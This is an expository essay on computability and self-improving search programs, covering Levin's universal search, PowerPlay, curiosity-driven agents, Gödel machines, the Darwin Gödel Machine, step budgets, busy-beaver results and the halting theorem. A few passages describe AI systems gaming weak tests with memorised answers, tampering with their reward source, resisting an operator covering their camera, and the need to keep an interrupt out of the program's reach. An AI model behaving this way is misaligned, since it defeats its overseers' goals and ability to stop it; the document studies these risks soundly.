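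Marchal (2001), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, replied with a small program. It prints 0.0 and 0.1, then 0.00, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11, then all eight strings with three digits after the point, and so on. By generating a real number between 0 and 1, he meant only that the program prints longer and longer beginnings of it. He did not claim that a dovetailer lists all the real numbers or builds a non-computable object.

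Schmidhuber and Marchal do not seem to disagree about the mathematics. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber says that it is easy to write a program that never halts and computes every finite beginning of every real number, although most real numbers have no finite description of their own. After 20 rounds, Marchal's program has printed all 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, and every real number between 0 and 1 begins with one of them. Many numbers share each beginning. For instance, 2/3, which is 0.101010… in binary, shares the beginning 0.101 with uncountably many others. Following one number from round to round requires choosing 0 or 1 each time. A simple rule makes these choices for 2/3, but no program can make all of them for a non-computable number. The output contains all of that number's beginnings, mixed with those of every other number, and no part of the run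 singles it out.

### The program that does the exploring

Leaving inputs aside, the whole procedure fits into four lines:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, … without end:
    write down program n
    for k = 1 to n:
        run the next step of program k, unless it has halted
```

The machine that runs these lines can be very simple too. Yampolskiy mentions a universal machine with four states, six symbols and only 22 rules. It would go through the list because of the instruction in the first line of the procedure, not because of those rules, and somebody has to put that instruction there. A program this short might also arise by chance, as the copiers did in the soup, but the machine would still explore only because that program was on its tape.

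A programmer can stop the exploration by changing the procedure's first line to "for n = 1 to 10". The same universal machine then runs only programs 1 to 10, for at most ten steps each, and halts after running at most 55 of their steps in total.

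## Giving the search a goal, or a drive to explore

A machine that dovetails on every program treats all outputs alike. A programmer can give it a goal by adding an instruction to test each output and halt if one passes.

In Turing's searches of the form "find a number n such that…", whoever sets the problem provides the goal by stating the condition that n must meet. The search for twin primes above 110 is one example. Every program has a number, so "find a program that plays chess" is another. A machine could solve it by trying the numbers in order, but Turing estimated in 1948 that a program sought in this way would have a number between 2^1000 and 2^1,000,000. Even the lower figure is about 10³⁰¹. A machine that had tested a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

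### What counts as a goal

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, John McCarthy called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever on it. A machine can still use a test that sometimes runs forever, as long as it dovetails the tests too.

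Such a search finds a solution if there is one. If there is none, McCarthy wrote, the machine "will never know enough to give up". He also thought it hopelessly slow, like looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in order. The search doesn't measure partial success, so a nearly right answer helps no more than one that is far off. Some worthwhile problems also have no test of this kind. A problem is not well defined in McCarthy's sense if its answers can be more or less satisfactory and nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved.

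### Levin's universal search

If there are two methods for solving a problem and nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time the faster method needs. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, presents mathematician Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search as an extension of this idea to all programs. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the computer's time, so a program of l bits gets a share of 1/2^l.

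In practice the search runs in phases. In phase k, a program of l bits gets up to 2^(k − l) steps, the same limit as in the rounds of Schmidhuber's program for computing all universes, but the machine now tests any output. The programs must be written in a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of a longer one. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. In phase 3 they get up to 4, 2, 1 and 1 steps, which add up to 8, or 2³.

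This works for any prefix-free code because, by the Kraft inequality, the fractions 1/2^l for all its programs never add up to more than 1. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses this inequality to work out how long the search takes. Phase k takes at most 2^k steps, so phases 1 to k together take fewer than 2^(k + 1). Suppose a program of l bits produces a solution, and running it and checking the result takes t steps. The machine finds the solution no later than the first phase in which 2^(k − l) is at least t. If t is a power of two, 2^k equals 2^l × t in that phase, and the whole search takes fewer than 2 × 2^l × t steps. Otherwise, t must be rounded up to the next power of two, which can almost double this bound.

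| Length of the program | Steps to run and check it | Phase that finds it | Upper limit on the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 20 | 2.1 million steps |
| 10 bits | 1,000,000 | 30 | 2.1 billion steps |
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 30 | 2.1 billion steps |
| 100 bits | 1,000 | 110 | 2.6 × 10³³ steps |

At a billion steps a second, the search in the top row takes about two milliseconds and the one in the bottom row about 80 million billion years. Without the prefix-free code, a search through all strings of up to 20 bits, with the same step limits, could take almost 40 million steps instead of 2.1 million, according to a formula in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015).

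Levin recalls describing his search as optimal up to a constant factor. The factor is 2^l, where l is the length in bits of the solving program, so it doesn't depend on the particular problem. If some 100-bit program factorises whole numbers faster than any other, Levin's search will be about 2¹⁰⁰ times slower than that program, however large the number. A factor this large is why nobody uses the search in this form on hard problems. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) restates the bound and remarks that a general solver nearly as good as the best specialised one would seem too good to be true.

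The factor shrinks if the machine can reuse what it has already found. Chedid describes a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, to write new programs as lists of references to earlier solutions. If four earlier solutions, each with a 5-bit name, can be combined into the 100-bit program, the machine needs to find only 20 bits, which takes about 2 billion steps instead of 10³³. Schmidhuber developed this idea in his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which works through a series of tasks and reuses solutions to earlier ones. Somebody still has to supply tasks whose solutions will be useful later.

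Levin's search also needs a fast test. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives matrix multiplication as an example the search handles badly. As far as he knew, checking a product took about as long as computing it by the fastest known method, and the search has to make many checks.

The search also favours short programs. Each extra bit of length delays finding a program as much as doubling its running time would, so ten extra bits delay it as much as running about a thousand times longer, as the table's two middle rows show. The test is the only information the machine has about the programmer's intention, so it returns the first output that passes, which may not be what the programmer had in mind. For example, if the goal is a program that sorts lists but the test uses only three short lists, a program with those three answers written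 into it may be shorter than one that sorts, and the search may find it first.

### Rewards for learning

A programmer can also make exploration itself the goal, using a test that some new result can always pass. Schmidhuber has worked on programs of this kind since the 1990s. One of his proposals rewards a machine for progress in compressing its record of everything it has observed. Call the record h, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compression program p needs to store it. When learning replaces an old compression program with a new one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

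C(old program, h) − C(new program, h)

For example, a record might contain 10,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A program that has not learned the pattern stores all 10,000 digits, while one that has might need only 50, so the reward for learning it is 9,950. The machine gets this reward once, because there is nothing more to learn from the pattern. A record of 10,000 coin tosses brings no reward, since no program is likely to compress it much. To keep earning rewards, the machine has to find regularities that it does not yet know but can learn.

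Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, contrasts theoretically optimal agents of this kind with a cruder method that is at least feasible. PowerPlay invents its own tasks, and keeps looking for the simplest one that its current problem solver cannot yet do:

```
repeat without end:
    take the next candidate program p, cheapest first
    let p invent a task T and a changed solver q, within a time limit
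    if p shows that the old solver fails T,
       and that q solves T and every earlier task:
        add T to the list and replace the old solver with q
```

A task might consist of an input, the required output, a limit on the solver's running time and a limit on its size. Without the time limit, the machine could run forever without determining whether the old solver fails. At first, even copying an input to the output counts as a new task, but it stops counting once the solver can copy in general. Doing an old task faster or in less memory can also count as a new task, and the programmer can require a minimum saving so that the machine does not spend its time on tiny improvements.

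The solver never loses a skill, because the machine rejects any change that makes it fail an earlier task. Nothing guarantees that the skills will be useful, though Schmidhuber hopes they will be, like the skills infants learn through play. But the conditions in the loop would also allow an endless series of tasks that each require memorising one more arbitrary answer. The preference for candidates that need little computation works against this only when a general rule takes less computation to find and check than another memorised answer.

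### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau, another computer scientist, defined agents that want nothing except knowledge. Such an agent starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It acts, observes what happens, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers observations it considered improbable, and an information-seeking agent, which prefers observations that change its probabilities. If w(ν) is the probability of environment ν before an observation and w′(ν) the probability afterwards, the information gained, in bits, is the sum over all environments of

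w′(ν) × log₂(w′(ν) / w(ν))

Suppose the agent can either press a button or toss a coin that it knows to be fair. It thinks it equally likely that the button always turns on a lamp or never does. Pressing the button raises the probability of one of these environments from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the other to 0, so the agent gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Tossing the coin changes no probabilities and gains nothing. The information-seeking agent therefore presses the button. The entropy-seeking agent at first finds the two equally attractive, because it gives each possible result of either action a probability of 1/2. Once it has pressed the button, it prefers the coin forever. This is why the entropy-seeking agent does badly in environments with random noise.

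An information-seeking agent that considers two environments possible can expect to gain at most one bit of information in total. The total can still be finite with infinitely many environments if their starting probabilities fall off quickly enough. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this fact in an agent called Inq, which pursues ordinary rewards but is more likely to stop and explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves that Inq's behaviour approaches the best possible in any computable environment if it plans over a bounded horizon. Exploring this way also worked well in experiments with manageable lists of environments.

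### The cost of trying everything

"The best possible" here means the best from wherever the agent is at the time. An agent stuck in a pit meets this standard if no other behaviour would earn more from there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that agents with this guarantee end up destroyed or incapacitated. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It can't rule out in advance any environment with computable probabilities. The proof also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal rewards forever.

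The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose an agent has jumped off ledges exactly five times and never does so again, although it keeps coming to ledges. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives maximal rewards forever after a sixth jump. In that environment the agent misses those rewards at every ledge, so its behaviour does not approach the best possible. The guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one, so the agent must jump again. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, and to any computable course of action of finite length, in any kind of situation that the agent can recognise and that keeps recurring.

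If one of these courses of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the attempts never end, the agent is destroyed with probability 1. The only alternative is that destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops reaching recognisable situations in which it could destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacity. They admit that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had any means of destroying itself, but a person or an autopilot that had lost all such means would also have lost most of its other abilities.

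The theorem gives no timeframe for any of this, and the agent could perform well for a long time first. The result also doesn't depend entirely on the absence of heaven, because the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including Inq, try everything whether or not there is one to reach.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/4 to it having already happened, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the switch never happens rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about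 0.455, so the agent stops exploring and may miss higher rewards for the rest of its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

They also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Its safety depends on finding a mentor who avoids dangerous actions.

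A machine that dovetails on all programs avoids this risk because it runs each program on its own simulated tape, so a program that erases every square it can reach doesn't affect the others. But the agent has only one environment, and some of its actions are irreversible.

### The Gödel machine

PowerPlay and the knowledge-seeking agents do not change the code that defines their goal. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites. The only restriction in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) is that the machine must prove a change is useful before making it.

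The user defines "useful" with a utility function, typically the expected sum of the rewards the machine will receive over the rest of its life. The user also supplies axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the rewards. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher is a version of Levin's search that gives short proof-writing programs more running time than long ones. It looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that making the rewrite now is better, according to the utility function, than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite.

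If the machine leaves its software as it is, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. The proof has to take this into account, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. In this sense, Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is globally optimal. The machine need not calculate the utility of either choice exactly. To justify a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, it may be enough to show that the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

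His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine would make rewrites that are useful only in the environment the axioms describe. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic also leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. Others may have proofs that the machine cannot find in its lifetime.

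Searching for proofs can be extremely slow. Hutter's algorithm of 2002 also searches through proofs, and on any well-defined problem it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with a proof of correctness and a quickly computable time bound, plus a fixed additional time. His estimate of this additional time for a proof of 1,000 bits contains the factor 2^1001. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber points out that Hutter's proof searcher is fixed and will always need such additional time, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite its own searcher to reduce it. The machine must first use its original searcher, though, to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

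Schmidhuber also considers whether the machine might replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. He answers that it would have to prove the replacement useful by its present utility function. This protects the utility function, but not necessarily what the user hoped to achieve with it. If the function adds up reward inputs, and the machine can prove that tampering with their source would increase the total, then tampering is useful by that function.

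### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of proof, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, may improve one language model's performance and worsen another's. Their system makes the change and then measures the result on programming problems.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on a few problems, then on more if it does well. If the child can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse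 than its parent. The language model stays the same throughout, so any improvement comes from the tools and working methods around it.

SWE-bench is a set of repair jobs on existing Python software, and Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds on each, the researchers compared the best agents with the original one:

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
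| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The bottom four rows are evidence that the agents had not just learned the peculiarities of one test or one model, although the gain from Polyglot to SWE-bench is small. The archive was also important. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored worse than its parent but had descendants that did better than any earlier agent. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the agents improved less. Progress also slowed over time when the original agent made every modification.

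A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility, and the proof can be trusted if the machine's axioms are right. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each change after making it, so it can detect improvement only in what the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made to raise a score could introduce unwanted behaviour, which the loop could amplify over generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and saw no harmful behaviour. The agents could not edit the part of the system that chose parents and maintained the archive.

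Later systems change these arrangements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent and its descendants (its clade) are. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, in which a rewrite has to be good for all the rewrites that follow it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another successor, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and has improved performance in several domains.

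### Motives or standing orders

Levin's search follows an instruction to keep searching until it finds something that passes a test. If someone replaces the test halfway through, the machine will search just as thoroughly for something else. PowerPlay also follows an instruction, but one with no stopping condition. It looks more like curiosity because it invents its own tasks, but Schmidhuber supplied the rule for accepting a task, and nothing in the loop protects that rule. Rewarding a machine for compression does not by itself make it protect the source of the reward.

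The information-seeking agent comes closer to having a motive than the blue-minimising robot, which fires without comparing anything. The agent compares the likely results of its actions and chooses the one from which it expects to learn most. If its list of environments included one in which a person was about to cover its camera, and it could stop that person, it might well do so. It would then be defending its access to information, although its program contains no line about cameras or defence.

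In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the drive to improve is mostly in the fixed loop. An agent edits its code because the loop prompts it to, and if it loses the ability to edit code, the loop discards it. If someone changed the test, the loop would select for whatever the new test measured.

Of all these programs, the case for a motive is clearest for the Gödel machine. Its utility function gives it a reason to make one rewrite rather than another, and it will replace that function only if the function itself rates the change as better. In the sense used for the blue-minimising robot, it defends its goal, at least against its own rewrites. But the machine takes the function as an axiom and never has to prove it, so if the user had put a minus sign in front of the function, the same machine would have defended the opposite goal.

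## Making the machine stop

Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks often say that he posed the halting problem that year, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever halt. They collected statements to this effect from eleven authors, including Hamkins.

### From running forever to halting

Turing wanted machines to print the digits of real numbers, which in general never end. He called a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing 0s and 1s forever, and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. A circular machine may stop because no rule applies, or it may keep moving without ever printing another digit. Turing counted both as failures. Petzold (2007) points out in *Turing and the Halting Problem* that even the machines Turing designed to compute functions never stopped. They printed the values for 0, 1,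 2 and so on in order, each as a row of 1s followed by a 0. For the function n + 1, the output begins 1011011101111.

Other logicians treated halting as the sign that a calculation had succeeded. According to *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021), halting was already part of Church's definition of calculation, in which one rewrites an expression step by step until no rewriting rule applies. In lectures he gave from 1941, Stephen Kleene had Turing's machines calculate a single value and then stop, because he doubted that Turing's own version was the easiest to use for functions on the whole numbers. Kleene's 1952 textbook contains the now familiar argument that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will stop. Martin Davis believed he first used the name "halting problem" in lectures that began in 1952, and he put it into print in 1958. He defined a computation as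 a finite series of steps that ends when the machine has no instruction for its situation, so a missing instruction makes the machine stop.

Three small programs that Lucas uses as examples show how far the two standards differ:

| What the program does | By Turing's standard of 1936 | By Davis's standard of 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once and prints nothing | failure | success |
| Prints one 0, then runs forever without printing | failure | failure |
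| Prints 0s forever | success | failure |

Printing a symbol can easily be converted into halting. Given any machine, we can replace each rule that prints a 0 with a rule that halts, and make the machine loop wherever it would otherwise have stopped. The new machine halts exactly when the old one would have printed its first 0. Lucas uses a similar construction to show that the halting problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Turing did ask the question about printing and proved it undecidable, which is one reason Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit for the halting problem.

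Whether a program should stop depends on what its user wants from it. A program that prints the digits of π forever is good by Turing's standard. Someone who needs only a thousand digits can add an instruction to halt after the thousandth without changing any of those digits.

### Stopping on success

The searches in the previous section halt when a result passes a test. Only this stopping rule guarantees that a search has found a solution when it halts, but, as McCarthy noted, the search never ends if there is no solution.

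*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 states that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine takes the even numbers in order and tries all pairs of smaller primes. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5, and will halt at the first even number for which no pair works. If the conjecture is true, the machine will run forever, and nothing on its tape will ever show that there is no exception to find. A similar machine with 744 states looks for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that there is no exception would not stop such a machine, because it only checks numbers.

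A programmer can improve on this by alternating between two searches, one for a solution and one for a proof that there is none, and halting when either succeeds. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof from the chosen axioms, the second search will eventually find it and the program will halt. The program can still run forever in some cases, because for any consistent set of axioms there are searches that never succeed but can't be proved from those axioms to be unsuccessful.

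### Stopping after a set number of steps

A step budget is a preset limit on how many steps a program may take. The universal machine U can impose one on any program by keeping a counter on its tape, subtracting 1 after each simulated step and halting when the counter reaches 0. The run is then certain to end, whatever the program does.

The budget cannot distinguish a slow program from one that runs forever. The adding machine takes 12 steps to add 3 and 4. With a budget of 11, U stops it one step before it finishes, with no more evidence about whether it would halt than after 11 steps of the program that prints 0s and 1s forever. In both cases, U should report "unknown".

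If the first budget is too small, U can start again with twice as many steps and keep doubling, as Levin's search does. A program that needs 1,000 steps fails with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which use 1,023 steps in all, and succeeds on the next attempt, for a total of 2,023. The total is always less than four times what the program needs. But if U may double the budget without limit, it will never stop running a program that runs forever, so somebody has to choose a largest budget to guarantee that U stops.

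### Stopping from outside

An operator can also stop the machine by hand. Turing's choice machines allowed for this in a way, since they wait for the operator's choice and go no further if it never comes. In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing distinguished screwdriver interference, in which someone changes a machine's parts, from paper interference, in which someone only gives it new information. The difference is not very important for a universal machine, because new symbols on the tape can change its behaviour as thoroughly as new parts could.

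A programmer can make U interruptible by having it check one square after each simulated step and halt if the operator has written a stop mark there. The run then ends within one simulated step of the operator's decision, as long as the simulated program can't write on that square or change the instruction to check it. Ordinary computers do something similar with a timer circuit, which returns control to the operating system many times a second even when a program is stuck in a loop.

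The operator still has to decide when to stop the run, and watching the machine may not help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine, Skelet #1, that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. At a billion steps a second, an operator would have to wait more than 10³⁵ years for the pattern to begin. The machine never halts, but showing this took a proof specific to that machine. An interrupt also makes the outcome depend on the operator's timing, so two runs of the same program on the same input can end differently.

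### Languages in which every program halts

The remaining method is to write the program in a language in which no program can run forever. The computer scientist David Turner argued that much ordinary software could be written this way, and called the approach total functional programming. Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, use similar languages.

Such a language restricts recursion, in which a function calls itself. For example, one can define addition by two rules:

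```
add(0, m)     = m
add(n + 1, m) = add(n, m) + 1
```

To find add(3, 4), the machine works out add(2, 4), which requires add(1, 4), which requires add(0, 4). That last value is 4, and adding 1 three times gives 7. The language accepts the definition because the first number is smaller in each new call, and a whole number can shrink only a finite number of times before it reaches 0. The same rule works for lists, where each call must receive a shorter piece of the list. The language must also have no unrestricted loops, and the programmer must say what happens in every possible case.

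One simple program that breaks the rule takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. This run halts, but the language rejects the program because the step from 3 to 10 makes the number larger. The language rejects programs whose halting it cannot verify, including many that do halt. Some proof assistants will accept a program like this if the programmer proves that some other quantity shrinks at every call. For this program, that would mean proving the Collatz conjecture, which Blanchard and colleagues call notoriously hard.

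Proof assistants need the restriction for a separate reason, to avoid accepting false theorems. In Coq, which Blanchard and colleagues used, a proof is a kind of program, and the theorem describes what the program must return. If programs could call themselves freely, Coq would accept a program as a proof of any statement, true or false, even if the program only called itself forever and never returned a proof.

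However, no such language can contain an interpreter for all its own programs, a program that takes the number of any program in the language and an input, and returns that program's output. Adding 1 to that output would produce the impossible function from the argument against T-Fortran. A machine that runs only programs in such a language is therefore not universal.

The interpreter becomes possible again if the number of steps it can run is limited. Blanchard and colleagues simulated Turing machines inside Coq, including many that never halt, by giving each simulation a step limit and returning "unknown" when it reached that limit. The same method shows that the language leaves out little. If the language can compute, for each input, enough steps for some program to finish, it can run the program for that many steps and get the answer. A function is therefore missing only if, for every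 program that computes it and every time limit the language can compute, the program exceeds the limit on some input.

These time limits can be enormous. Turner's restrictions allow a program that computes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits, and then counts down to 0. It is certain to halt, but no physical computer would last long enough to finish. Turner also allowed programs that should not halt, such as operating systems, by treating endless streams of output separately from finite data. A program may produce a stream forever as long as each piece arrives in finite time, which is close to what Turing required of his machines in 1936.

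### Choosing a cut-off for 26.6 trillion machines

How much a step budget misses depends on the programs. In one of the best tests, described in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) set out to run every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. They wanted to know how often each short string of 0s and 1s appears as output, since strings that appear often tend to have short programs.

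A five-state machine needs ten rules, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each rule can write either symbol, move left or right, and enter any of the five states, which gives 20 possibilities. Alternatively, it can write either symbol and halt, which gives two more. There are therefore 22¹⁰, or 26,559,922,791,424, such machines.

The researchers needed to consider only 4/11 of the list, because mirror images behave alike and some machines halt or escape on their first step. Of the machines in that portion, 42 per cent had no rule that halts. During the runs, the simulator also checked for machines that move in one direction over more fresh blank squares than they have states, because such a machine has repeated a state and will continue forever. The program that prints alternating 0s and 1s does this. A second check detected machines that shuttle between two squares, like the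 two-rule program described earlier.

All other machines had a limit of 500 steps. No four-state machine that halts runs for more than 107 steps, and the researchers allowed about 4.6 times as many, rounded up. They knew this limit was too low for at least one five-state machine, which other researchers had already shown to halt after 47,176,870 steps. With the 500-step limit, the project took 18 days on 25 processors. A limit of 47,176,870 would have made each run that didn't halt about 94,000 times longer, and the project could have taken more than 4,000 years.

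The published results don't directly state what share of the machines halted, but one can work it out. The string "0" made up 17.5 per cent of all outputs. As Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2015), in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations*, explain, a machine can produce this string only by writing 0 and halting on its first step, and one machine in 22 does that. So about 26 per cent of all the machines halted within 500 steps. This continues a slow decline in the exact figures for smaller machines, which come from *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011):

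| States | Machines | Share that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30.4% |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 | about 26% within 500 steps |

To see what the cut-off missed, Soler-Toscano and colleagues ran about 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted after step 500. Almost 1.5 billion were still running at step 5,000, and the researchers could not say whether any would halt later.

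They also fitted a curve to the running times. It fits the very short runs, which are by far the most common, but is unreliable for long ones. In this curve, the share of machines that halt at step k is proportional to e^(−0.793k), so each step has less than half as many halting machines as the one before. The formula gives a chance of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷³ that a halting machine runs for more than 500 steps, which they considered negligible. At that rate, there should be no such machines among 26.6 trillion, but their sample contained 50.

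Blanchard and colleagues have since determined whether each five-state machine halts. They worked from a shorter list, which counts machines as one if they differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. It has 181,385,789 entries, of which 48,379,894 halt. Of the machines that halt, 12,459 run for more than 130 steps, 183 run for more than 4,100, and none runs for more than 47,176,870.

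These 183 entries give a minimum for how many halting machines the 500-step budget missed. A run that long must use all five states. There are 24 ways to name the four states other than the first, two directions to build the machine in, and two symbols it could write as it halts, so each entry stands for at least 96 machines on the full list. The budget therefore missed at least 17,568 machines, or about 2.5 in every billion that halt.

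Cutting off long runs hardly affects the results for common strings, but it matters more for the rarest ones, since the least frequent string in the results accounted for only about 1.1 in a billion outputs. The cutoff also removed the machines most likely to produce long outputs. The longest string the project recorded had 49 symbols, while the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps leaves 4,098 ones on its tape.

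Some theory supports the hope that a modest time limit will catch nearly every program that halts. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, prove that one can compute a time after which a program still running has less than a chosen probability, such as one in a million, of ever halting. Their proof assumes a probability distribution over running times, so the cut-off is only as reliable as that assumption. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, use the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, to describe the share of halting programs that take very long. They also show that, for the universal machines they study, the fraction of programs that halt does not converge. The smooth decline in the table is therefore a poor guide to larger machines.

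### Machines with finite memory

All of this assumes an endless tape. A computer with n bits of memory in total, including those that record what its processor is doing, can be in only 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or repeat a state. If it repeats a state, it will loop forever.

The same reasoning applies to a Turing machine that stays within a fixed stretch of tape. Soler-Toscano and Zenil point out that a machine with k states and two symbols, confined to s squares, has at most 2ˢ × s × k different conditions. For five states and 12 squares this is 245,760, so a five-state machine that has run for more steps than that without leaving its 12 squares will never halt. The general problem is hard because the tape is endless. The program that prints alternating 0s and 1s repeats the same four steps,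 but always on new squares, so it never returns to an earlier condition.

In principle, then, one can find out whether any isolated physical computer will halt by running it for long enough. In practice the numbers get out of hand almost immediately:

| Memory | Most steps before halting or repeating | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | about 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
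| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 300 bits | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

A laptop has tens of billions of bits, but many of its programs halt or loop early. Running two copies of the computer, one twice as fast as the other, and comparing them after each step can detect an early loop. If the copies are ever in the same state while still running, the program is in a loop. Both this method and counting up to 2ⁿ need about twice the memory of the computer under test.

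A machine with limited memory can take only a limited number of steps before it halts or repeats itself, and a step budget ensures that every run ends. Both limits also exclude some computations. The 500-step budget excluded the machine that leaves 4,098 1s on its tape, and a computer with n bits of memory cannot run a program that needs n + 1, so strictly speaking it is not universal.

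## Knowing in advance whether a program will stop or keep to its goal

If a machine could determine beforehand which programs halt, it could run those to the end and skip the rest, without a step budget. No program can determine this for all programs, and the proof is short.

### The halting theorem

Suppose a program H takes any program p and input x, always halts, and correctly determines whether p halts on x. Hamkins and Nenu give the usual argument that H cannot exist, which uses H to build another program, q. Every program has a number, so a program can receive its own number as input.

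1. Given the number of a program p, q asks H whether p halts on its own number.
2. If H answers yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers no, q halts at once.

When q runs on its own number, it uses H to check whether q halts on that number. q then loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do.

For example, suppose the tester H runs p for 500 steps and answers yes if p has halted by then, and no otherwise. When q runs on its own number, H simulates 500 steps of that same run. The simulated q is still working through its own copy of H when the 500 steps run out, so H answers no, and the real q then halts. Raising the limit to a million steps produces a different q, which takes more than a million steps to halt. A tester can avoid the error by answering "unknown", but then it no longer answers every question.

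Running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts, but no general method can confirm that a program never halts. If some program could list every program that runs forever, a machine could run all programs in parallel while generating that list. Every program would eventually either halt or appear on the list, so the machine would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

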